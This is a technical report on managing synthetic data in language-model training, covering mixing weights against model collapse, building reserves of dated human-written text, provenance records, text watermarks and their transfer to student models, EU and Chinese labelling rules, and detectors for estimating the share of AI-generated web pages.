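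Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, find the same number for linear models with more parameters than examples, which fit their training data exactly and choose the smallest weights that do so. Each round provides new real labels for the same inputs, plus synthetic labels from the previous model. Let w be the weight on the real labels and v the long-run error due to noise, measured in units of the error from one set of real labels alone. The new model picks up noise from both sets of labels and inherits part of the old model's error:

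v = w² + (1 − w)² + (1 − w)²v

Solving for v gives (w² + (1 − w)²)/(w(2 − w)), with these values:

| Weight on real labels | Long-run noise error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no synthetic labels) | 1.00 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 |

The synthetic labels help as long as the real ones get more than a third of the weight. A separate part of the error, which comes from having fewer examples than parameters, doesn't depend on this weighting. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, Garg and colleagues show that the best weight on real labels is at least one half in the cases they analyse.

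Synthetic labels contain no new observations, but they help in this example because the developer throws away the real labels from earlier rounds, and the previous model's output preserves some of the information in them. Garg and colleagues give reasons why a developer might have to do this, such as legal duties to delete data or labels that go out of date. A developer who could keep all the real labels would do better to average them, and the noise error would then fall towards zero.

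The 0.618 weight also applies only to batches of equal size. In the simplest case, where the model estimates an average from k generated samples for every human one, the same algebra gives k·w² + w = 1, where w is the best total weight on the human batch. With k = 10, w drops to about 0.27, but each human sample should still count nearly four times as much as each generated one.

This is consistent with Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that weighting fails in their main setting. In that setting, the synthetic labels come from a fixed source, and collecting more of them doesn't change their mismatch. The best weight on those labels goes to zero as real data become plentiful.

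### Why a safe percentage doesn't carry over

Suppose a task can tolerate an extra error of 0.001 from synthetic data. In the simple formula above, α²c² must then not exceed 0.001. If c² is 1, the synthetic share can be at most about 3%. If c² is 0.1, the limit is 10%, and if c² is 0.001, the whole dataset could be synthetic. A developer using a single generator may face different limits on different tasks, because a model that writes good children's stories may still be poor at dosage calculations.

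The limit also depends on how much data the developer plans to train on. A synthetic share that does no visible harm at 10,000 examples can limit how far the error falls at a million. Model size matters too. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models only on synthetic stories, the deeper models did better than the 12-layer model below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion. Results also depend on what "10% synthetic" means. It can be a tenth of the newest batch, a tenth of everything collected so far or a tenth of the weight in training, and a result for one doesn't transfer to the others.

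In their survey, Xie and Hu suggest ranges for the share of synthetic data: 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They sensibly call for more human data where mistakes do more harm. But they cite no experiment for the numbers, so the ranges are unproven rules of thumb. The quality of the generator also matters, since a 10% share from a bad one can do more damage than 90% from a good one.

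A developer can get a better answer by comparing the mixed model with a human-only model at several dataset sizes, using small models to save money. If the mixed model's loss stops falling as the dataset grows while the human-only model's keeps falling, the synthetic share is too high for that generator at that scale. The developer should repeat the test when the generator changes. For a loop, the test should run over several rounds, because at α = 0.9 even a process that eventually converges can get worse at first.

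## Building a reserve of human-written data

A comparison with a human-only model means little unless people wrote the text it was trained on. The simplest way to be confident of that is to collect documents that demonstrably existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since these are very unlikely to contain a modern language model's output. Newer text has to come from publishers, paid writers or users, and the evidence of who wrote it is weaker.

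### Old text and old steel

People often compare such text to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in the 1940s that air carried radioactive particles into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from German warships sunk at Scapa Flow after the First World War. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits Kyle McDonald with an early version of the comparison, from December 2022.

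John Graham-Cumming, former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, built a website called Low-background Steel that links to text, images and video from before the spread of generated content. According to *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025), its entries include a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of open-source code from February 2020 that GitHub later stored in a former coal mine. Developers still have to check what the linked sources contain.

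The comparison with steel becomes less accurate over time. Fallout declined after the 1963 test-ban treaty, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments, whereas the generated share of the web is still rising. But old text, like old steel, can be contaminated later. Clean steel can become radioactive if a welder joins it with rods containing thorium, and old text can pick up generated passages if somebody cleans it with a language model.

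### Establishing a date

The date printed on a web page is weak evidence of when its text was written, because the site's owner can set any date and can rewrite the page without changing the date. A crawl date is better evidence because an outside party recorded it. If Common Crawl, which has collected pages since 2008, fetched a page in 2019, then the text it fetched existed in 2019. The developer should take the text from the 2019 crawl file rather than download the page again, because the page may have changed since.

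If a developer has only a recent download of a document, an archived copy may supply the date. The usual source is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. OPB's *a peek inside the busy home of the internet archive* (2025) puts the Archive's daily intake at about 100 terabytes, or roughly a billion addresses. The archived copy has to match the download's text as well as its address. If the texts differ, the developer should keep the archived copy.

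A cryptographic hash helps to show that a file hasn't changed. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and altering a single character produces a completely different one. If an archive published the hash of a dump in 2022 and a copy downloaded in 2026 has the same hash, the copy is identical to the 2022 file. A hash contains no date, though, so it proves a file's age only if someone trustworthy recorded the hash at the time. It is also best to hash the raw file rather than extracted text, because a newer extraction tool may change the spacing and therefore the hash.

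Wikipedia is convenient because its servers store every revision of an article with the time of the edit. A developer can take the last revision before the cut-off, rather than the current version, which may include text added last week even if the article dates from 2005. Dates in code repositories are less reliable because Git, the standard version-control system, takes them from the programmer's own computer. A dated capture by an outside archive such as Software Heritage avoids this problem. Code also needs an earlier cut-off than prose, because GitHub gave the first users access to Copilot, a model that writes code, in June 2021.

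Printed books are easy to include in a reserve, even when their catalogue dates are incomplete. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) found a valid date for only 67.8% of the 1,075,899 records in Harvard Library's scanned collection. But they counted entries such as "18uu" as invalid, which cataloguers use when they know the century but not the year. Such a date is precise enough for a reserve, because the developer only needs to know that the book is older than language models.

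None of this proves that a person wrote the text. Long before 2022, spammers were filling web pages with automatically generated text and site owners were publishing machine translations. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported machine-generated text in C4, a corpus made from a 2019 web crawl, including patents that software had translated into English. Text like this can't pass on the traits of a modern teacher, so it is mainly a quality problem, and ordinary spam filters remove part of it. It probably deserves more attention in languages with little original writing online, where translations may make up much of what a crawler finds.

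It seems sensible to record with each document the kind of evidence that supports its date. A book scanned from paper deserves more confidence than a page in a 2019 crawl, and a page dated only by its owner deserves much less than either.

### The main open collections

Several groups have published large collections of public-domain and openly licensed text. They chose documents mainly for their legal status, so none of these collections is a ready-made reserve.

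| Collection | Size | Period | What a developer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | About 60% of the Harvard collection behind it dates from 1820–1920 | Volumes with no usable date |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | From the 18th century or earlier to 2024 | Recent documents, and old ones that a model has corrected |
| Common Pile v0.1 | 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources | Centuries-old court decisions to late 2024 | Recent web text, code and transcripts |

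*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) excludes datasets generated by language models because it is legally unsettled whether an open licence can cover the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. The collection may well still contain generated text that people posted under their own names, since it was gathered in late 2024 and includes web pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots. It also includes transcripts of human speech from more than 1.1 million YouTube videos, produced with Whisper, a speech-recognition model.

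*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes OCRonos, a tool built on the language model Llama 3 8B that repairs errors made when software reads scanned pages. OCRonos is generally faithful to the source, but it can rewrite badly damaged text, so a document in the corpus from 1850 may now include sentences that a model composed. The creation year in the metadata lets a developer select old documents but doesn't reveal such passages. Cargnelutti and colleagues took a safer approach and published the original scanned text alongside the processed version.

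These collections are small compared with what frontier developers use. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, which is seven to eighteen times the whole of Common Corpus. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Most of that text has no open licence, and a developer would still have to establish when it was written.

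Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on open text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both were competitive with models of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers repeated some sources up to 16 times, which probably hurt the model's performance. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. A small model can therefore be trained on this kind of text alone, but a large one would need it mixed with other data.

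### What old text lacks

A reserve that stops in 2022 contains nothing about later events, and skills learned from it can also become outdated. For example, in April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables, removed the "append" method for adding rows. A model trained only on older code would keep using this method, and its code would now fail.

Old text also contains outdated language and attitudes. Books from 1890 don't show how people write messages today, and Langlais and colleagues had to build a filter for the offensive material in their historical documents. Choosing text by licence leaves further gaps. Kandpal and colleagues' models did well on academic knowledge but poorly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They suggest that their collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. A web crawl with a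 known date would fill some of those gaps, but its text usually has no clear licence.

So the reserve needs a steady supply of new human writing. The loops in the previous section that returned to the truth also depended on fresh human data.

### New text from people

Publishers can sell their archive or a feed of new articles. The archive may go back decades, and printed editions can confirm its dates. For new articles, the publisher's name is no longer proof of human authorship. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and estimated that models had written about 9% of them at least in part. A buyer could ask for the archive first and require the publisher to label generated passages in the feed.

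Forums have a similar problem. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers within a week of the chatbot's release, but moderators can remove only the answers they recognise. Posts from before the release are safer if the developer takes them from a data dump that also predates it.

Commissioned writing can fill specific gaps in the reserve, such as a new code library or a rare medical problem. But people paid to produce text quickly have a strong reason to use a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a detector of model-generated text that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*,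 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a rate of about 30% among workers who received no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Those were short, poorly paid tasks, so the figures may not apply to specialists paid a good hourly rate. They also date from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots at work. But if a developer plans a training set that is half human text, and 30% of the commissioned half comes from a model, the true human share is 35%. The developer also doesn't know which model was used, and that model may share a base model with the student. Paying writers for their time instead of their volume would weaken the incentive to use a model. Recording drafts and keystrokes gives better evidence than a signed promise, though a writer can still retype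 a chatbot's answer.

User interactions are the third source. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about people's genuine interactions with systems to become more valuable as generated text spreads. Such data are current and show what people want. In WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, more than 30% of requests involved creative writing, which Langlais and colleagues note is poorly represented in training data. But the assistant's half of every conversation is model-generated, and the user's half needs checking because people paste in generated essays for correction and programs send requests that no person typed. Edits, ratings and follow-up questions are often more useful than long pasted passages. The developer also needs users' permission to train on any of this data.

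### Blocked crawlers and paid licences

Website owners have made new text harder to collect. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the number of sites that block AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, while outright blocks cover 5%. Well-maintained sources are more likely to block crawlers, so a crawler that respects the blocks loses more than 5% of the good text. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries a substantial part of the web's traffic, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

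This mostly doesn't affect old copies. Jesse Dodge, who led the C4 study, told Scientific American that text scraped from a public website in 2018 will stay available even if the site removes it. But having a copy doesn't give anyone the right to train on it.

The blocks now affect archives too. The New York Times has stopped the Wayback Machine from saving its site. In the Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls this "collateral damage" in the conflict between AI companies and publishers. He also recalls a senior researcher at the newspaper telling him that staff find material in the Wayback Machine that is missing from their own archives. A developer who wants to show in 2030 that an article in its reserve existed in 2026 may have only the publisher's word as evidence.

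Organizations with enough money can pay for human-written data instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times 20 to 25 million dollars a year to use its content. A university group can't match that, and will have to rely on open collections, old web crawls and whatever writing it can commission.

### Training data or test set

A reserve has two uses that compete for the same documents. As training data, it preserves rare content and anchors later rounds of training to human writing, so volume and breadth matter most and a little generated text does limited harm. As a test set, it shows whether a model is drifting away from human writing. A test set can be very small (ten million tokens would be about 0.004% of Institutional Books), but it has to contain less generated text, because such text tends to be easy for models to predict.

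The test documents must also be new to the model, which rules out the most obvious sources. Nearly every base model was trained on Wikipedia as it stood in 2022, so a low loss on it may reflect memorization. A developer who trains from scratch can set documents aside beforehand. Anyone who starts from a downloaded base model needs text that was probably never in its training data, such as newly scanned books or private archives.

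Removing duplicates takes more care here than in ordinary data cleaning. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-token sequences. That threshold is reasonable for cleaning a training corpus, but it would miss a web page that reproduces half of a test document. Holding out whole books, authors or websites is safer than holding out random pages.

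Old text alone is a poor test of current writing, because a model can get worse at modern conversation while its loss on Victorian prose barely changes. The developer should add a small set of new pieces written under supervision and report the scores on old and new text separately. Supervised writing is expensive, and a test set is probably the best use of it, because a few hundred pieces are enough for a useful test but would make little difference in a pretraining corpus.

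## Marking generated text and recording where data came from

Human documents need outside evidence of who wrote them and when. Text that a developer generates needs none, because the developer knows where it came from and only has to write it down. A provenance record takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes per document and should contain at least the following:

| Field | Example | What it helps the developer find |
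|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Name, exact version, base model | Everything from a teacher with an unwanted trait |
| Prompt or seed | Template 14, topic "tides" | A template that keeps producing the same text |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | Batches that left out rare content |
| Filters passed | Name, version and score | Text that a faulty filter let through |
| Parent documents | Hashes of the source pages | Every rewrite of a given page |
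| Round and date | Round 4, 12 May 2026 | Batches from before or after a change |

Xie and Hu recommend logging the decoding settings (such as top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens), filters and lineage of every batch of synthetic data. If later output becomes more repetitive, or the model gets worse on rare subjects, the developer can trace the responsible batches, reduce their share and go back to the last stable checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. This is more engineering advice than an experimental result, but it takes very little effort to follow.

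Suppose a developer discovers in round 5 that the teacher from round 2 had an unwanted trait, and wants to remove the affected data. The developer can use the model field to find that teacher's documents and the parent field to find later rewrites of them. But models trained on those documents may have the trait too, and their output went into rounds 3 and 4. To find that output, the developer also needs a manifest for each training run, listing the documents used and how often each was used. Deleting documents doesn't change the weights of a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the first affected batch.

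Reweighting is a milder remedy than deletion. If low-temperature batches are crowding out rare content, the developer can sample them half as often. The records also show which samples are human, and the developer needs that information for any scheme that gives human samples more weight.

The parent field also protects the test set. If a model rewrites a held-out human page and the rewrite ends up in training, a search for duplicates may miss it because the wording has changed, but the parent's hash will still match the hash of the held-out page.

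A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the record should include the date of the request. The developer should store the generated text too, since the same prompt and random seed may not reproduce it on different hardware. Any later cleaning changes the document's hash, so the cleaned version needs its own record that lists the previous version as its parent.

### Source tags during training

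A developer can also tell the model where training documents came from, for instance by putting one short tag before every synthetic document and another before every human one. The model can then learn facts from both kinds while associating each style with its tag. When people use the model, the developer supplies the human tag or no tag.

The most direct evidence comes from machine translation. Developers often create extra training pairs by having a model translate target-language sentences back into the source language, so the source sentences are synthetic. Adding noise to these sentences was known to help, but in *Tagged Back-Translation* (2019), Caswell, Chelba and Grangier replaced the noise with a single tag on each one. This worked about as well for English–German and better for English–Romanian. They concluded that the noise had helped mainly by showing the model which sentences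 were synthetic.

For language models, the evidence comes from tagging documents by website. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out in a final phase so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary pretraining with 33% less data. But Higuchi and colleagues (2025), who trained models on artificial grammars, found that such tags can hurt performance when a prompt is too short for the model to infer the kind of text.

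None of these experiments tested whether tags slow down collapse over many rounds or keep a teacher's trait from spreading to untagged output. A developer who wants to rely on tags for either purpose should first compare a tagged run with an untagged one.

### How a statistical watermark works

A provenance record stays in the developer's database. Once somebody posts the text on a website and a crawler collects it, the link between the two is gone unless the text itself carries a mark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to add one. For each new token, the generating program does the following:

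1. It combines the last few tokens, called the window, with a secret key to get a seed for a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. It samples the next token as usual.

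The lists change with every window, so no word is green throughout and a reader sees no pattern. Anyone with the key and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, and doesn't need the model to do so. If g of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the text contains 90, then z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts of this length would score so high.

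A common threshold is z = 4, for which *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a developer who tested a billion human-written pages against one key would wrongly discard about 30,000, too few to matter much for a training set. Missing generated text is a bigger problem, especially when the text is short. To reach z = 4, a 1,000-token text needs about 31% green tokens, but a 50-token text needs 50%. Marked text is also harder to detect when it is mixed with unmarked text. If the 200 marked tokens above appear in a page with 800 unmarked ones, the page has about 290 green tokens and z falls to 2.9.

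Text also carries almost no mark when it has only one sensible continuation. With δ = 3, a green token's odds rise about twentyfold. If the model considers all tokens equally likely, it picks a green one 87% of the time instead of 25%. But if it gives a red token 99.9% probability, it still picks that token about 98% of the time.

### SynthID-Text and its deployment

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, whereas SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes only how the program chooses at random among likely tokens. For each token, the program runs a knockout tournament among, say, eight candidates drawn according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute three pseudorandom scores for each candidate. It then pairs the candidates and keeps the one with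 the higher first score in each pair, choosing at random if they tie. It uses the second score in the next round and the third in the final. The winning tokens tend to have high scores, and a detector with the key checks for this tendency over the whole text. If all eight candidates are the same token, the tournament has no effect.

According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released the code for use with software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models, and by early September its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as supported. The mark covers text obtained through the API or other companies' cloud services, so it can end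 up in purchased synthetic datasets as well as on web pages. Vappingo, a proofreading company, reports that OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026 and began introducing it for some ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU.

Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Anthropic says its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability. But ratings of single answers don't measure variety across millions of documents. With a fixed key, the same few words always lead to the same scores, so a large synthetic corpus might repeat certain choices more often than an unmarked one. A developer who marks training data should probably measure this repetition.

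### What marks can remove from a training set

A developer that watermarks its models' output can use its key to test a new web crawl and discard the pages that score high. This keeps its chatbot's text out of the training data for its next model. For synthetic data that never left the company, a provenance record works better than the watermark test because it doesn't depend on the text's length or word choice.

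The method doesn't work on text from other companies' models. Anthropic explains that its key can only help to show whether Claude was involved, and that another company's model would have a different key or use a different method. If every large company filtered its crawls using only its own key, each would still train on text generated by all the others' models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, are even harder to watermark. The sampling program usually adds the watermark, and a user who runs the model can leave that step out. Researchers have trained models to produce watermarked text directly from their weights, but a user can remove the watermark by fine-tuning the model again. Companies are now adding watermarks to new text, but they can't add them to text that is already online, such as the unmarked output of Claude models from before August 2026.

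Short passages, factual statements and most code offer too few choices for a strong mark. Light editing will probably leave only part of a mark, and a complete rewrite removes it.

A developer who removes all marked text may lose human ideas and facts along with the model's phrasing. If Claude translates a person's essay, for example, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though a person wrote the original. But if Claude only corrects the essay's spelling, the mark will probably be too weak to detect.

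Files can also carry a cryptographically signed record of how they were made or edited, using C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anyone with suitable software can read the record without a secret key. But OpenAI warns that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it. Plain text has nowhere to store the record, so developers should read any C2PA data in a document before extracting the text.

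### Traces of watermarked text in a student

A watermark can remain detectable after a student model has learned from the marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, watermarked with the green-list method. They mixed these with unmarked examples in various proportions and fine-tuned Llama 1 on each mixture. The watermark made little difference to the student's general performance. Its average score on four benchmarks was 15.7% when all the training data was marked and 15.8% when none was.

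The trace arises because a given window always has the same green list. If the window occurs repeatedly in the marked training data, green tokens follow it more often than chance would suggest, and the student learns to favor them. The student has no such bias after windows that were absent from the marked text, so counting green tokens in its ordinary output reveals little.

Sander and colleagues therefore fed marked text into the student, recorded the token it gave the highest probability at each position, and tested whether too many of these predictions were green. With access to the student's weights, they could detect marked data that made up only 5% of the fine-tuning set, even though they tested the student on other text from the same teacher. The p-value, the probability of so strong a result if the student had not been trained on marked data, was below 10⁻⁵. When they could read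 only the student's answers, marked data had to make up at least 10% of the set, and they scored 600,000 tokens, equivalent to about 10,000 queries.

If the tester has the exact training examples, the trace can be detected in both cases even when only 1% of the data is marked. Without them, the result depends heavily on the length of the window. When all the data was marked and the tester could see only the student's answers, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Fine-tuning the student again on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. When 10% of the data was marked, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

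The test can easily give a false positive. A student may copy a green token from the marked text in its prompt, and the test may count repeated phrases many times. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such cases, one version of their test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never been trained on marked data. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out another source of error. If the watermark comes from selecting whole passages instead of favoring individual tokens, an unrelated model with similar language patterns will also predict too many green tokens.

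Later work extended the result to other kinds of training. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three different watermarks all carried over when a 3-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher's worked solutions. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can spread even if the student never sees the teacher's text and receives only numerical scores for its own answers. The student picks up a detectable preference for certain answer forms and solution strategies. This preference remains after further training, but a deliberate attempt to remove it weakens it. Transfer can fail in image models. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found no transfer to latent diffusion models, which compress each image before learning from it. For one of the watermarks, compression alone erased the mark.

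The owner of a commercial teacher model also rarely has access to a suspected copier's weights or training data. *Watermark Basins* (2026) therefore develops a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. It describes the earlier open-weight test, which uses the copier's training examples, as idealized.

A developer who trains students could use the test as a backup if provenance records are lost. If each teacher marks its output with a separate key, the developer can later check whether a student learned from a particular teacher. A positive result doesn't identify which documents the student trained on or show that the student inherited a trait. Sander and colleagues' student picked up the watermark from a teacher with a different base model, and traits don't reliably transfer between different base models.

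### What the law requires

Text watermarks have spread recently mainly because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as generated, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment gives systems that were already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's questions and answers page for its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

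The code itself is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires most files to carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Signatories must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens, even though watermarks are less reliable at that length than in very long texts. About 190 organizations had signed by July 2026, and The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

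These rules don't give other developers a practical way to filter generated text out of a web crawl. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to businesses that must check marks for their own compliance, but it doesn't list companies that want to clean a training set. Google's public checker for Gemini doesn't accept pasted text, according to Vappingo, and the public tool that OpenAI describes is for images. A developer with access would still have to send each page to every company's detector. Sharing the keys would be faster, but anyone with a key could also forge the mark or work out how to remove it.

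China's rules rely more on labels that need no secret key. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on generated text in many services, such as chatbots, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label identifies the content as synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check for this label and warn users about content that is or may be synthetic. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

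Visible labels are more useful for filtering text than a watermark with a secret key, because a crawler can read a label if it is still on the page. But a user can easily copy the text without the label, and the Chinese measures let a provider supply unlabelled output on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log. The EU also requires visible labels on generated text, but only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

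A developer can still use the labels that remain. Web-cleaning software often discards notices at the top and bottom of a page, which can include labels such as "AI-generated". The crawler should therefore copy any such label and the file's metadata into the provenance record before it extracts the text.

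## Detecting and removing AI-generated text from web crawls

Few generated pages carry a label or watermark that an outside developer can read, so developers have to identify the rest with detectors, which judge a page by its wording. A detector's performance is measured by its sensitivity, the share of generated pages it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of human pages it flags by mistake. Both rates limit what a filter can achieve and affect estimates of how much generated text the web contains, because researchers make those estimates with the same tools.

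### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. The company Pangram made its open model by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. The model scores each new text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). These classifiers work best on text that resembles their training examples.

Binoculars, the other detector that matters here, needs no labelled examples. It relies on the fact that language models usually find generated text easy to predict. Low perplexity alone would be a poor test, because a person's cake recipe is predictable too, while a model's answer to a bizarre request may not be. Binoculars therefore has two closely related language models read the text and computes a ratio:

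score = (one model's average surprise at the actual text) / (its average surprise at the other model's predictions)

The denominator of the Binoculars score estimates how surprising a model's own writing would be in the same context. If the actual text is hardly more surprising than that, the score is low and Binoculars flags the text as generated. It wrongly flags text that the models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) built a website classifier on Binoculars, which misclassified a site hosting the Bible as generated.

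Visokay and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, then ran them on English pages captured by Common Crawl before 2022, where almost any flag had to be a mistake. The table gives the false-positive rates on those pages and the detectors' sensitivity on separate test texts.

| Text | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
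| Human, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Human, .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Human, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Human, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Human, English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Generated, English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Written by a person and a model together, English | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Generated, other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |

On real web pages, the false-positive rates were 3% to 5% instead of the intended 1%, and far higher for Pangram on bilingual pages. The false positives cluster on particular sites, which suggests that Pangram often responds to a site's template rather than its prose.

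Neither detector is much use outside English. Binoculars' sensitivity was only 15.1%, so Visokay and colleagues didn't run it on non-English pages. Pangram's sensitivity of 36.3% is an average over a few languages, measured on the output of models from 2023. The calibration texts don't cover the languages of more than half of the non-English pages in the sample.

Pangram's commercial model is much better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 70.8% of the same non-English texts. But Pangram charges by the word, and He and Govindan estimate that using a proprietary detector would have cost them over 300 times as much as their open one.

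Detectors can also perform better on test collections than on web crawls. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the AI-generated English texts, depending on the collection, but only 8–13% of the pages that Pangram flagged in recent crawls. Some of those pages may be Pangram's false positives, but Binoculars is probably still missing a lot of the AI-generated text now on the web.

### How much there is to remove

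If a share p of all pages is generated, a detector with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f will flag the share s·p + f·(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If a detector with s = 72% and f = 4.5% flags 20% of a crawl, the true share of AI-generated text is 15.5/67.5, or about 23%.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction on pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to estimate a separate false-positive rate for each combination of language, page length, type of domain and position in the link network, and took the sensitivity from the test collections. They allowed both rates to shift once after 2021, since the web's text has changed, and weighted the results to represent all pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Their estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval of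 22.9% to 24.4%.

That interval is too narrow, I would guess, if read as the full uncertainty.

Fifteen variants of the model gave results between 22.3% and 24.2%, but all of them assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once. In a small pilot that let the rates drift gradually, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed, and the data were insufficient to determine which version was right. No crawl after 2021 is known to be human-written, so a rise in flags could come from more generated text or more false alarms.

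The differences between kinds of pages are more certain than the overall share. Visokay and colleagues find a gap between well-connected and peripheral sites, and they estimate that AI generated or edited 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without any English. The share is 29.5% on .com, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It is about twice as high on pages of 300 words or more (30.2%) as on pages under 150 words (15.2%). Because developers train on tokens and longer pages contain more of them, generated and edited pages may supply more than 24% of a crawl's text.

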